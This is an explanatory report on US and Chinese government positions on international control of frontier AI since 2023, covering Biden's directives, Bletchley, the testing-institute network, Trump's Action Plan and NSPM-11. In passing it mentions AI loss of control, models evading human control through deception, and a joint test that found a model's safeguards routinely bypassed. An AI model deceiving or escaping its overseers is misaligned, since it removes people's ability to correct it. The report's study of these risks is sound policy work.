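# US and Chinese official positions on international control of frontier AI since 2023

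## What would international control of frontier AI mean, and who speaks for each government?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those about to surpass them. International control means any arrangement in which states accept shared rules, checks or decisions over these models. The United States and China matter most because their companies lead the field by a wide margin. Since 2023, both governments have stated views on the subject in laws, presidential orders, speeches, United Nations votes and texts they negotiated with each other. Those views concern very different things. International control includes both an emergency line between two capitals and a jointly owned laboratory, and a government can want the emergency line without having considered the laboratory.

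### Frontier models and what it takes to build them

A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing software code or operating a computer, while older AI systems mostly did one thing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. They feed a network of connected nodes an enormous number of examples, and whenever the network errs, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called the model weights. After training, the weights are a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose file the developer has put online for anyone to download, and the developer cannot recall it. Developers that keep the file private have to guard it, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*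 (2025) cites a finding by the research institute RAND that companies may be unable, without government help, to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

There is no agreed point at which the frontier begins. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in China, defines it by what models can do and sets no size threshold. Regulators, however, prefer a number they can check. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds a marker of roughly 10²⁶ calculations used in training in South Korea's rules and a Chinese standards committee's framework, and a comparable one in a draft bill in the US Congress.

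That number helps explain why so few organizations can take part. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so a cluster of 100,000 would need about a month to reach 10²⁶. "Compute" means these chips and the data centres that house them, both for training a model and for running it afterwards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

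Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%, but this leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's real total. AI developers often rent their compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier, and owned very little of it. A single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American data centres, according to Stanford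 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Washington and Beijing between them have legal authority over nearly every company that matters in frontier AI, so a bargain between the two could put much of frontier AI under international control. But private firms own the American chips and weights, so to keep a promise to share them, Washington would need the firms' consent, a very large purchase or a law.

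This concentration holds only for the most advanced models. A developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, for a tiny fraction of the stronger model's cost. This quickly spreads abilities to other developers, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier.

Governments worry that people might misuse these models, for instance to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. They also worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them.

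### Six degrees of international control

Scholars have sorted the possible arrangements in several ways. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sorts them by function into four model institutions: a commission that assesses the science, an agency that sets and enforces rules, a collaborative that develops frontier AI and spreads access to it, and a joint project for safety research. Sorting them by what a state gives up is more useful for reading government statements.

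1. Dialogue. Officials meet and exchange views on what AI can do and where the dangers lie. A state gives up some time and whatever information it chooses to disclose, and can leave whenever it likes. The talks on AI that China's Foreign Ministry announced in May 2026, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), are of this kind.

2. Warning each other of incidents. Each side promises to tell the other when something has gone badly wrong. It gives up some secrecy about its own failures, at the moment when disclosure is most embarrassing and most useful to a rival. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is the familiar precedent, and the incident channel that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to create is its AI counterpart. Such a line puts no limit on what either side may build.

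3. Common standards and tests. States agree on what developers must measure before releasing a model, and how. A state gives up some freedom to write its own rules, and its companies bear the cost of complying. Civil aviation works this way: a UN agency sets safety standards, and a government that cannot follow one has to notify the others.

4. Verified limits. States accept a ceiling on what they build and let others check that they keep to it. They give up a capability they could have had, and some privacy at sensitive sites. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, to try out ways of policing a treaty limit on their size. An outside proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would apply the idea to AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts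 progress towards superintelligence, here in the researchers' sense of AI far beyond human ability, and each would verify the other's compliance by its own means.

5. An international body with power to license or inspect. Here the judgement passes from the rival to a third party, and a state gives up the last word on whether its own laboratories comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, sometimes at short notice, is the model that people cite most. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds two cautions. Enforcement falters when relations between the powers are bad. And export controls, the rules by which a government forbids or licenses the sale of technology abroad, belong to states and not to the IAEA, so an AI agency that wanted to restrict chips would depend on its members to do it.

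6. Pooling. States develop frontier AI together, with shared computing power, know-how, weights and decisions. A state gives up exclusive possession of the technology and sole authority over it. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual comparison. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* prefers Intelsat, the satellite network that the United States launched in the 1960s with other countries as part-owners. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common term for AI that matches people across the board.)

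The order of these degrees is rough, and a government can skip some of them. Two allies, for example, might pool their work without ever inspecting each other. With dialogue, warnings and common tests, each government still decides alone what its country builds. Limits and inspections constrain that decision but leave the chips, weights and researchers where they were. Only pooling changes who holds them. A government's enthusiasm for talks is therefore weak evidence that it wants a joint project. An organization's place on the scale depends on its powers, not its name, and this applies to WAICO, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that China has initiated in Shanghai, as much as to any organization in Washington.

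### What a pooled project would share

Members of a joint frontier project would have to settle five matters.

- Compute: which chips and data centres the project uses, in whose territory they stand, and who can switch them off.
- Data and know-how: the training material, the methods and the engineers' working experience. Once a partner has learned these, nobody can take them back.
- Weights: who holds the finished file, and whether any member can copy it and leave.
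- Benefits: who may use the model, on what terms, and how members divide the income.
- Decision rights: who chooses what to train, when to stop and what to release.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that the research group Forethought presents as work in progress, is one of the few designs that include numbers. It would place half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other member countries, and give the leadership of every founding member access to a kill switch. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder only a part. Votes would follow equity, with 52% for the United States. Most decisions would need a simple majority, while major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore carry any ordinary decision alone and block any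 major one, while the other founders could block a major decision only by acting together. Even a plan that shares hardware generously can leave most decision rights with one government, and of the five matters, decision rights are the one that vague offers of "joint development" tend to leave out.

The same list distinguishes pooling from two similar practices, neither of which gives a foreign state a say in what is developed next. A company that publishes open weights shares the model file but keeps its training methods, data centres and next model. A government that lets its firms sell chips or cloud services abroad shares compute for money.

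It is disputed whether rivals could pool AI development at all. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sees one attraction in a "CERN for AI": adversaries could take turns raising their investments, and the more a country had put in, the less likely it would be to have a project of similar size hidden at home. The paper also warns that this could be among the most radical expansions ever of the power of international organizations, and that no existing proposal clearly explains how to govern such a project to everybody's satisfaction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) avoids this difficulty by leaving the rival out of development. It assigns inspection and development to separate institutions and gives development to a partnership of American allies. An "international" project can therefore include China or be directed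 against it, and statements on pooling are hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

### What counts as an official position

Official statements take many forms, which differ in how many people had to agree to the statement and how hard it is to reverse.

| Form | What it commits the state to | How a government gets out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Law or treaty | Binding duties, at home or towards other states | Repeal by the legislature, or formal withdrawal |
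| Presidential directive (executive order, memorandum) | Instructions to federal agencies | A later president revokes it with a signature |
| Leader's statement | A political promise without legal force | The leader changes course, at some cost in credibility |
| Vote at the UN General Assembly | Support for one text, which does not bind | A different vote the next year |
| Readout | One side's own summary of a meeting | The other side may never have accepted the wording |
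| Remark by an official | The speaker's account of policy that day | A superior corrects it |

China has no exact equivalent of the presidential directive. The closest are regulations issued by the State Council (China's cabinet) and published decisions of the Communist Party's leadership. A Party decision usually signals the more lasting intention.

A leader's statement can carry weight if it is specific. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) records. No treaty backs this agreement, but both presidents stated the same position.

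Readouts need more care because the two governments can describe the same meeting differently, as they did after the September 2026 summit between Xi and President Donald Trump. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", whose next exchange "will occur in November 2026". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026". According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration has preferred since that month as a name for artificial intelligence in general, not only for machines beyond human ability. Xinhua's list doesn't include that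 agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Both texts include a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, so it is reasonable to treat these as what both sides accept. They amount to less than a treaty, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement.

Officials' remarks often contain the most detail but deserve the least trust. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue in which the two countries would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His wider agenda included checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found neither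 item in China's public summary. Until Beijing confirms these two items, they are American hopes for the talks.

Many prominent proposals on AI don't represent any government's position. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and news reports sometimes treated this recommendation as American policy. The 269-page AI bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June 2026 was also not policy, only a discussion draft. An executive order that Trump signed the same month, on testing models before release, does state the government's position. Companies speak only for themselves, even very large ones with political allies. In China it is harder to tell who speaks for the government, because universities, standards committees and firms work closely with the state. The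 World Internet Conference report, for example, had contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and several state-linked institutes, but it states that it represents no country's position.

### The offices that matter

Five offices in Washington handle most of the US government's work on international AI policy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) drafts AI strategy and often presents it abroad. The National Security Council coordinates the departments on security and prepares the president's decisions. The State Department negotiates with other governments and casts US votes at the UN. The Commerce Department runs export controls, including those on AI chips. The Treasury, which would not ordinarily be on this list, is included because Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the US delegation to the AI talks with China.

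Bessent discusses AI risk with Beijing but does not decide which chips China may buy. Asked about approvals for chip sales to China, he said he did not know about them and pointed to the Commerce Department, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The Biden administration similarly divided the work among the State Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Commerce, according to Chivvis and Hsia's study of its China policy for the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

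China's Foreign Ministry announces positions, answers reporters and carries proposals to the UN, but it mostly explains policy rather than making it. The State Council issues plans and regulations. One of its vice premiers, He Lifeng, is Bessent's counterpart and met him in New York before the September summit, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services offered to the Chinese public and is also the office of a Party commission. All of these bodies answer to the Party leadership under Xi, who is the Party's general secretary and the country's president. When Xi commits China to something in a speech, ministries repeat the wording for years. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson's answer at a daily briefing carries much less weight, particularly if it goes beyond what Xi has said.

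## What did the Biden administration want to share, and what did it want to keep?

The Biden administration set out its frontier AI policy in two presidential directives, an executive order of October 2023 and a National Security Memorandum of October 2024. Between those dates, it joined China in a declaration on AI safety and launched a network of testing institutes that did not include China. The administration offered safety principles to every country, including rivals, and test methods to friendly governments. It ordered a study of joint development with a few allies. It meant to keep the technological lead, the best chips, the model weights and the engineers for the United States.

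### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. These are large general models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

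Until the Commerce Department set technical criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

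These were reporting requirements. Developers did not need a licence to train a model, and the order did not limit model size. But a government that knows where the big clusters are and who holds the weights has much of the information it would need to verify an international limit, if it ever agreed to one.

In the order, Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The companies would have to name the customer, and foreign resellers of their services would have to pass on the same information. The proposal covered customers from allied countries as well as Chinese ones. It would have given the US government information about foreign training runs without giving foreign governments any about American ones.

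The order's principles on international work are broader than its instructions. The section on principles promises to promote AI safety and security "with other nations, including our competitors", but the section that assigns international tasks doesn't mention competitors. It directs the State Department to build an international framework for managing AI's risks and to encourage "allies and partners" to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made. The Commerce Department was to lead work on technical standards, also with allies and partners. The State Department and USAID were to write a handbook and a research agenda for developing countries. None of these tasks involves building a model with another country.

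### Two days at Bletchley Park

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or failures of human control. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier safety, and keep meeting.

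They promised little beyond that. Each country would write its own risk-based policies, which could differ with national circumstances. The declaration encourages developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but no government agreed to mandatory tests, limits or inspections. As a step toward international control, it is a commitment to dialogue, with some hope of shared science. It is useful mainly as evidence that Beijing and Washington endorsed the same description of the danger.

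Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the summit's opening session that countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to an official translation quoted by Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters. He also called for sharing AI knowledge and making the technology available to the public on open-source terms. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, that day's report from the state news agency Xinhua, emphasizes a larger role for developing countries and an international mechanism with universal participation, but omits the open-source call. Wu's claim of equal rights was probably aimed at American limits on chip sales to China, which were then a year old. A vice minister's speech is weak evidence of what Beijing would share, but it shows that China wanted more access to the technology as well as more safety.

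On the second day a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, together with ten companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list includes the United States but not China, so the practical work on measuring the risks began without China, although it had taken part in describing them. The listed governments planned to have new models tested before and after release, to work towards shared testing standards, and to pass results to countries where a model would be used, if they could do so securely. Their statement refers to working with governments that have "aligned interests".

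### The network of safety institutes

That smaller group became, with few changes, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks; Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of Bletchley. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the network at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but did not become initial members, and that Kenya became the tenth member. The other nine were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya had been in the second-day session at Bletchley.

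The American institute chaired the members' first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. TIME reported that the members described the network as a forum for technical experts to work towards a common understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them. They chose three subjects: synthetic content such as faked images, tests of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. The American and British institutes had just examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, and both found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. This work is cooperation on common tests, the third of the six degrees of international control.

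Chinese membership in the network was an open question at first. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a think-tank paper written before the San Francisco meeting, treats it as undecided. The mood at the meeting was less open. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who did not speak for the administration, said in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". The network was meant to test frontier AI, but it left out one of the two countries developing it. On the day the meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model thought to be the first to rival o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model.

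### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

The 2023 order had called for a separate directive on AI and national security. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25, or NSM-25. A classified annex covers, among other things, how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The public text, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), refers to "competitors" throughout and never names China. But national security adviser Jake Sullivan discussed China by name in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), and told an audience of officers that American companies had given the country a lead "that we want to extend".

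The memorandum sets three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards; and to keep building a "stable and responsible framework" for international AI governance with allies and partners.

Most of the orders that support the American lead in AI concern talent, computing and secrecy. Biden made it a national security priority to help highly skilled foreigners enter and work in the United States. He ordered the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to use all their legal powers to bring such people in quickly, after vetting. This openness is competitive, since it draws engineers away from other countries.

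On chips, the aim is for the United States to keep developing the most sophisticated AI semiconductors and building the most advanced data centres. White House staff and the Energy Department were to speed up permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines. The public text contains no new export controls, which Washington issued separately through Commerce Department rules. But Sullivan presented the limits on competitors' access to advanced chips as part of the same policy, and previewed what became the January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's CSET, also links the memorandum's protection of chip technology to the controls on China.

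The section on espionage begins from the judgement that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances for their own security purposes. Biden ordered a review of intelligence priorities to better detect such threats, and a list of the points where foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain. The committee that vets foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would give outsiders access to training techniques, algorithmic improvements or "critical technical artifacts". That last term covers anything that would make a powerful model much cheaper to recreate or use, including model weights and, in some cases, training data and code.

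The memorandum also directed the American AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could behave harmfully on their own. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

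The State Department had to write a strategy for international AI governance that covered allies, the United Nations, the G7 and technical bodies, with "guidance on engaging with competitors". The strategy was to promote shared definitions, norms and standards. These had to be "as consistent as possible" with American domestic policy, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and other texts that Washington supported, including the General Assembly resolution of March 2024. So the administration wanted other countries to share rules that already resembled its own. Biden cited as precedents the regimes against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the looser governance of the internet. The section on international governance does not propose an inspectorate, a limit on models or a common laboratory.

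Biden wrote that the United States should measure its success by both the "preeminence" of American technology and American leadership in developing global norms.

Biden had less than three months left in office when he signed. Several of the main deadlines fell to his successor's officials.

| What agencies had to do | Days allowed | Date due |
|---|---|---|
| Review intelligence priorities for threats to American AI | 90 | 22 January 2025 |
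| Write the strategy on international AI norms | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| Study joint development with allies | 150 | 23 March 2025 |
| Seek early tests of at least two frontier models | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| List weak points in the AI supply chain | 180 | 22 April 2025 |

### Did the memorandum leave room for joint development with a rival?

The public text neither forbids nor permits the United States to develop AI with China. Its only instruction on developing AI with other countries concerns "select allies and partners". It told the Defense Department to work with State and the intelligence director's office to study whether such work was feasible, and to draw up a possible list of countries, forums and projects. The text's stated reason is that alliances give the United States "significant advantages over competitors", which makes co-development a way of staying ahead of China.

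The offer was modest even for allies. The passage is in the memorandum's part on using AI for national security, so the projects were probably military and intelligence tools rather than the next frontier model. A smaller provision allows "trusted international collaborators" into a federal pilot programme that lends computing power to universities and independent researchers. Neither passage offers a foreign government shared ownership of weights or a vote on what to train.

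The phrase about engaging with competitors is the best argument that cooperation with China remained possible. A State Department official could have read it to allow joint safety research, for example on how to test whether a model is deceiving its operators. It is much harder to read it as allowing a shared frontier project, because the partners would have to pool compute, know-how and weights, and agencies had orders to protect all three. The memorandum also lists "research collaborations", alongside insider threats and cyber espionage, among the methods that competitors have used to collect American science, so it would have treated a joint laboratory with Beijing as a route for theft.

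The policy therefore seems to have excluded joint development with China in practice, although Biden never announced such a rule. The classified annex could be more explicit. A simpler explanation for the silence is that nobody drafting the memorandum considered joint development with China realistic.

### Internationalism or containment?

On 8 October 2022, the day after Washington announced sweeping chip controls, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused it of politicizing and weaponizing technology and said it would not "stop China's development", Jeong reported in *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*. Mao was speaking about chips, a year before the executive order. Applied to the later AI policy, which admirers can call internationalist, the charge would be that Washington was containing China and using the language of safety to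 make that look respectable.

Considerable evidence supports this view. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), an official said that Biden had ordered the memorandum to "maintain our edge over rivals". The chip controls aimed to keep China from training the most capable models, and the testing network excluded China. To Beijing, the offer must have looked like an invitation to adopt American norms without access to the hardware they covered.

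But the charge does not fit the safety measures well. The 2023 reporting duties fell mainly on American companies, and a government interested only in holding China back would not have needed to ask OpenAI for its red-team results. The administration also kept talking to Beijing, in Geneva in May 2024 and in Lima that November, where Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons. Sullivan said that the United States should "always be willing" to discuss AI with China, to understand the risks better and correct misperceptions. He also insisted that the talks did not lessen American concern about China's use of AI for repression.

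Former officials describe their aim as something between the two readings. Chivvis and Hsia (2026) interviewed 33 of them for *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*. In this account, the administration accepted that the Chinese Communist Party would stay in power, treated technology as the central contest, and used diplomacy to keep the contest from turning into war. Chivvis and Hsia call this "competitive coexistence". They warn that their interviewees may have flattered themselves, so the account is better evidence of intentions than of effects.

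On the whole, "containment" describes the administration's policy on advanced chips well, but not its policy on safety rules. The administration was willing to accept common principles, and perhaps common tests, with China while China remained behind. The two readings differ over its motives, but under both, it did not intend to share with Beijing the means to build frontier AI.

### What became of these texts

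President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (note in Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later, he signed an order telling officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

NSM-25 stayed in force for another 16 months. Trump signed a memorandum rescinding and replacing it on 5 June 2026, the date given in Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) blames the Biden text for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The associated guidance was also rescinded, according to ExecutiveGov. Biden had addressed his memorandum to the commerce secretary and the ambassador to the United Nations, among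 others, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to neither. The change in addressees is only a small clue to policy, but Commerce had run the testing of models, and the UN mission had helped with the strategy on norms.

In December 2025 the network of institutes dropped "safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's member of the network, lists the same ten members, including the United States but not China. The Bletchley Declaration is not legally binding, and neither Washington nor Beijing has needed to withdraw from it.

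## What does the Trump administration reject, and what does it offer instead?

From January 2025 the Trump administration told other governments that it would not accept international rules for AI and that they should build on American technology instead. It offered to sell friendly countries chips, data centres and models, and organized a group of them to secure the supply of materials and parts. None of its public offers gives these countries a vote on what American companies build next. In autumn 2026 Trump began to talk about AI's dangers, which makes it harder to judge how firm the refusal is.

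### Dominance as policy, and the refusal in Paris

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order on AI, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order is barely two pages long and mentions neither allies nor competitors, whereas Biden had promised to work with both on AI safety. It gave senior White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to lead the review of Biden-era measures.

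Vice President JD Vance explained the policy to foreign leaders on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which followed the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. He said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities from the speech: making American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and pursuing growth that benefits workers. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Vance as saying that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

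Vance aimed most of his criticism at Europe. He complained that EU laws on online platforms and data privacy hurt American companies, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. He referred to China only by implication, saying that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and promising to "block such efforts full stop", according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*.

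The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, while China and nearly 60 other countries and regional bodies signed it. The signatories call for open, inclusive and sustainable AI and for better coordination of international governance (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They also reaffirm two UN projects, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. A British spokesperson objected that the text was too vague about global governance and national security. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

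The Paris statement that the administration refused to sign set no limits on frontier models and required no tests. It contained so little on safety that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged governments not to sign it. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how Washington would treat a serious proposal on loss of control. But the statement imposed no obligations, so the administration evidently objected even to a nonbinding endorsement of multilateral governance.

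### The seven international items of the AI Action Plan

The plan Trump had ordered came out in July 2025. Its first two pillars, innovation and infrastructure, concern the American economy, and the third concerns other countries. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes the third pillar's aim as turning the American lead into "an enduring global alliance" while keeping adversaries from "free-riding" on American work. The full text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists seven items under this pillar.

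| Item | What US agencies should do | What it asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Export American AI | Help groups of companies sell complete AI packages abroad | Buy them, and meet American security requirements |
| Counter Chinese influence in governance bodies | Argue there for rules that favour innovation and American values | Support those rules |
| Enforce controls on AI chips | Explore location checks on chips, and watch for smuggling | Accept closer monitoring where the risk is high |
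| Close gaps in controls on chipmaking | Control components as well as whole machines | Nothing directly |
| Align protection measures | Press allies to adopt American export controls | Adopt them, or face penalties |
| Evaluate security risks in frontier models | Test American models and those of adversaries | Nothing |
| Invest in biosecurity | Require screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Adopt similar screening in time |

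The complete package in the first item, which officials call the "full stack", consists of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. The plan offers it to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" because they would otherwise buy from America's rivals. Since the package includes standards, customers would adopt American technical rules along with the hardware.

The plan is milder about governance bodies than the administration's later speeches. It names six, including the UN, the OECD and the G7, and complains of burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and attempts by Chinese companies to shape standards for facial recognition. But it tells the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in such bodies to argue for better rules, and it doesn't call for leaving them. Biden's officials, by contrast, had considered the G7's code of conduct worth promoting.

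The item on aligning protection measures is the most coercive. If partners keep supplying what America withholds, the plan proposes using the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US licensing to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and secondary tariffs, which penalize a country for its dealings with a third one. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* criticizes the plan for treating partners mostly as customers or as obstacles. That fairly describes the five items on trade, influence and controls.

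The last two items come closer to a shared interest in safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department had renamed from the American AI Safety Institute, would test frontier models for the help they might give with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The reasoning is that dangers found in American models now will probably appear in adversaries' models later. This continues Biden's testing policy, but the plan does not provide for sharing results with other governments. The only common international practice it describes is on biosecurity, and it would apply to laboratories that make DNA to order, not to AI developers. The international pillar does not propose talks with China, although the Biden administration had held some.

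### What replaced Biden's national security memorandum

In June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with NSPM-11, which mostly directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt commercial AI quickly and from several suppliers. Its stated purpose is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

NSPM-11 has no equivalent of Biden's strategy for international AI norms or his study of joint development with allies. Its only provision on allies first requires the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technology and "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. The State Department must then work out how to engage allies on those threats and share the findings. Another country's AI rules can therefore become an intelligence target. Trump did not specify which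 countries this covers, so it could include European laws as well as Chinese ones.

The memorandum requires the AI systems that the agencies adopt to be reliable, "steerable, and controllable", which means that people can monitor and correct them. But Trump treats control as a requirement for suppliers, and nothing in the text suggests negotiating about it with another state.

One of its requirements is that no company or adversary be able to disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) extends this to any entity, "commercial or otherwise", that lacks prior approval. This requirement would complicate a joint project even with allies. If American forces came to rely on a model from a joint project like the one Forethought designed, an ally's access to the kill switch would break the rule as the fact sheet states it, unless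 the US government had approved that access beforehand.

The memorandum also calls for "joint" exchanges of data and models, but these would serve only American national security agencies. A classified annex was due within 90 days and could include more about allies.

### "We totally reject global governance of AI"

On 20 February 2026 (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026), Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Kratsios, who led the American delegation, was repeating a position from a speech at the UN the previous September, which Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* quotes.

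*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) gives the administration's reasons. Kratsios argues that governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He says international bodies bring bureaucracy and central control, which slow the adoption of AI, and that the efforts they invite countries to join are either symbolic or require those countries to give up self-determination. In his view, rules made in the name of safety increase the danger that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control", and a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He cites nuclear power, whose promise went unrealized for decades, as a historical warning.

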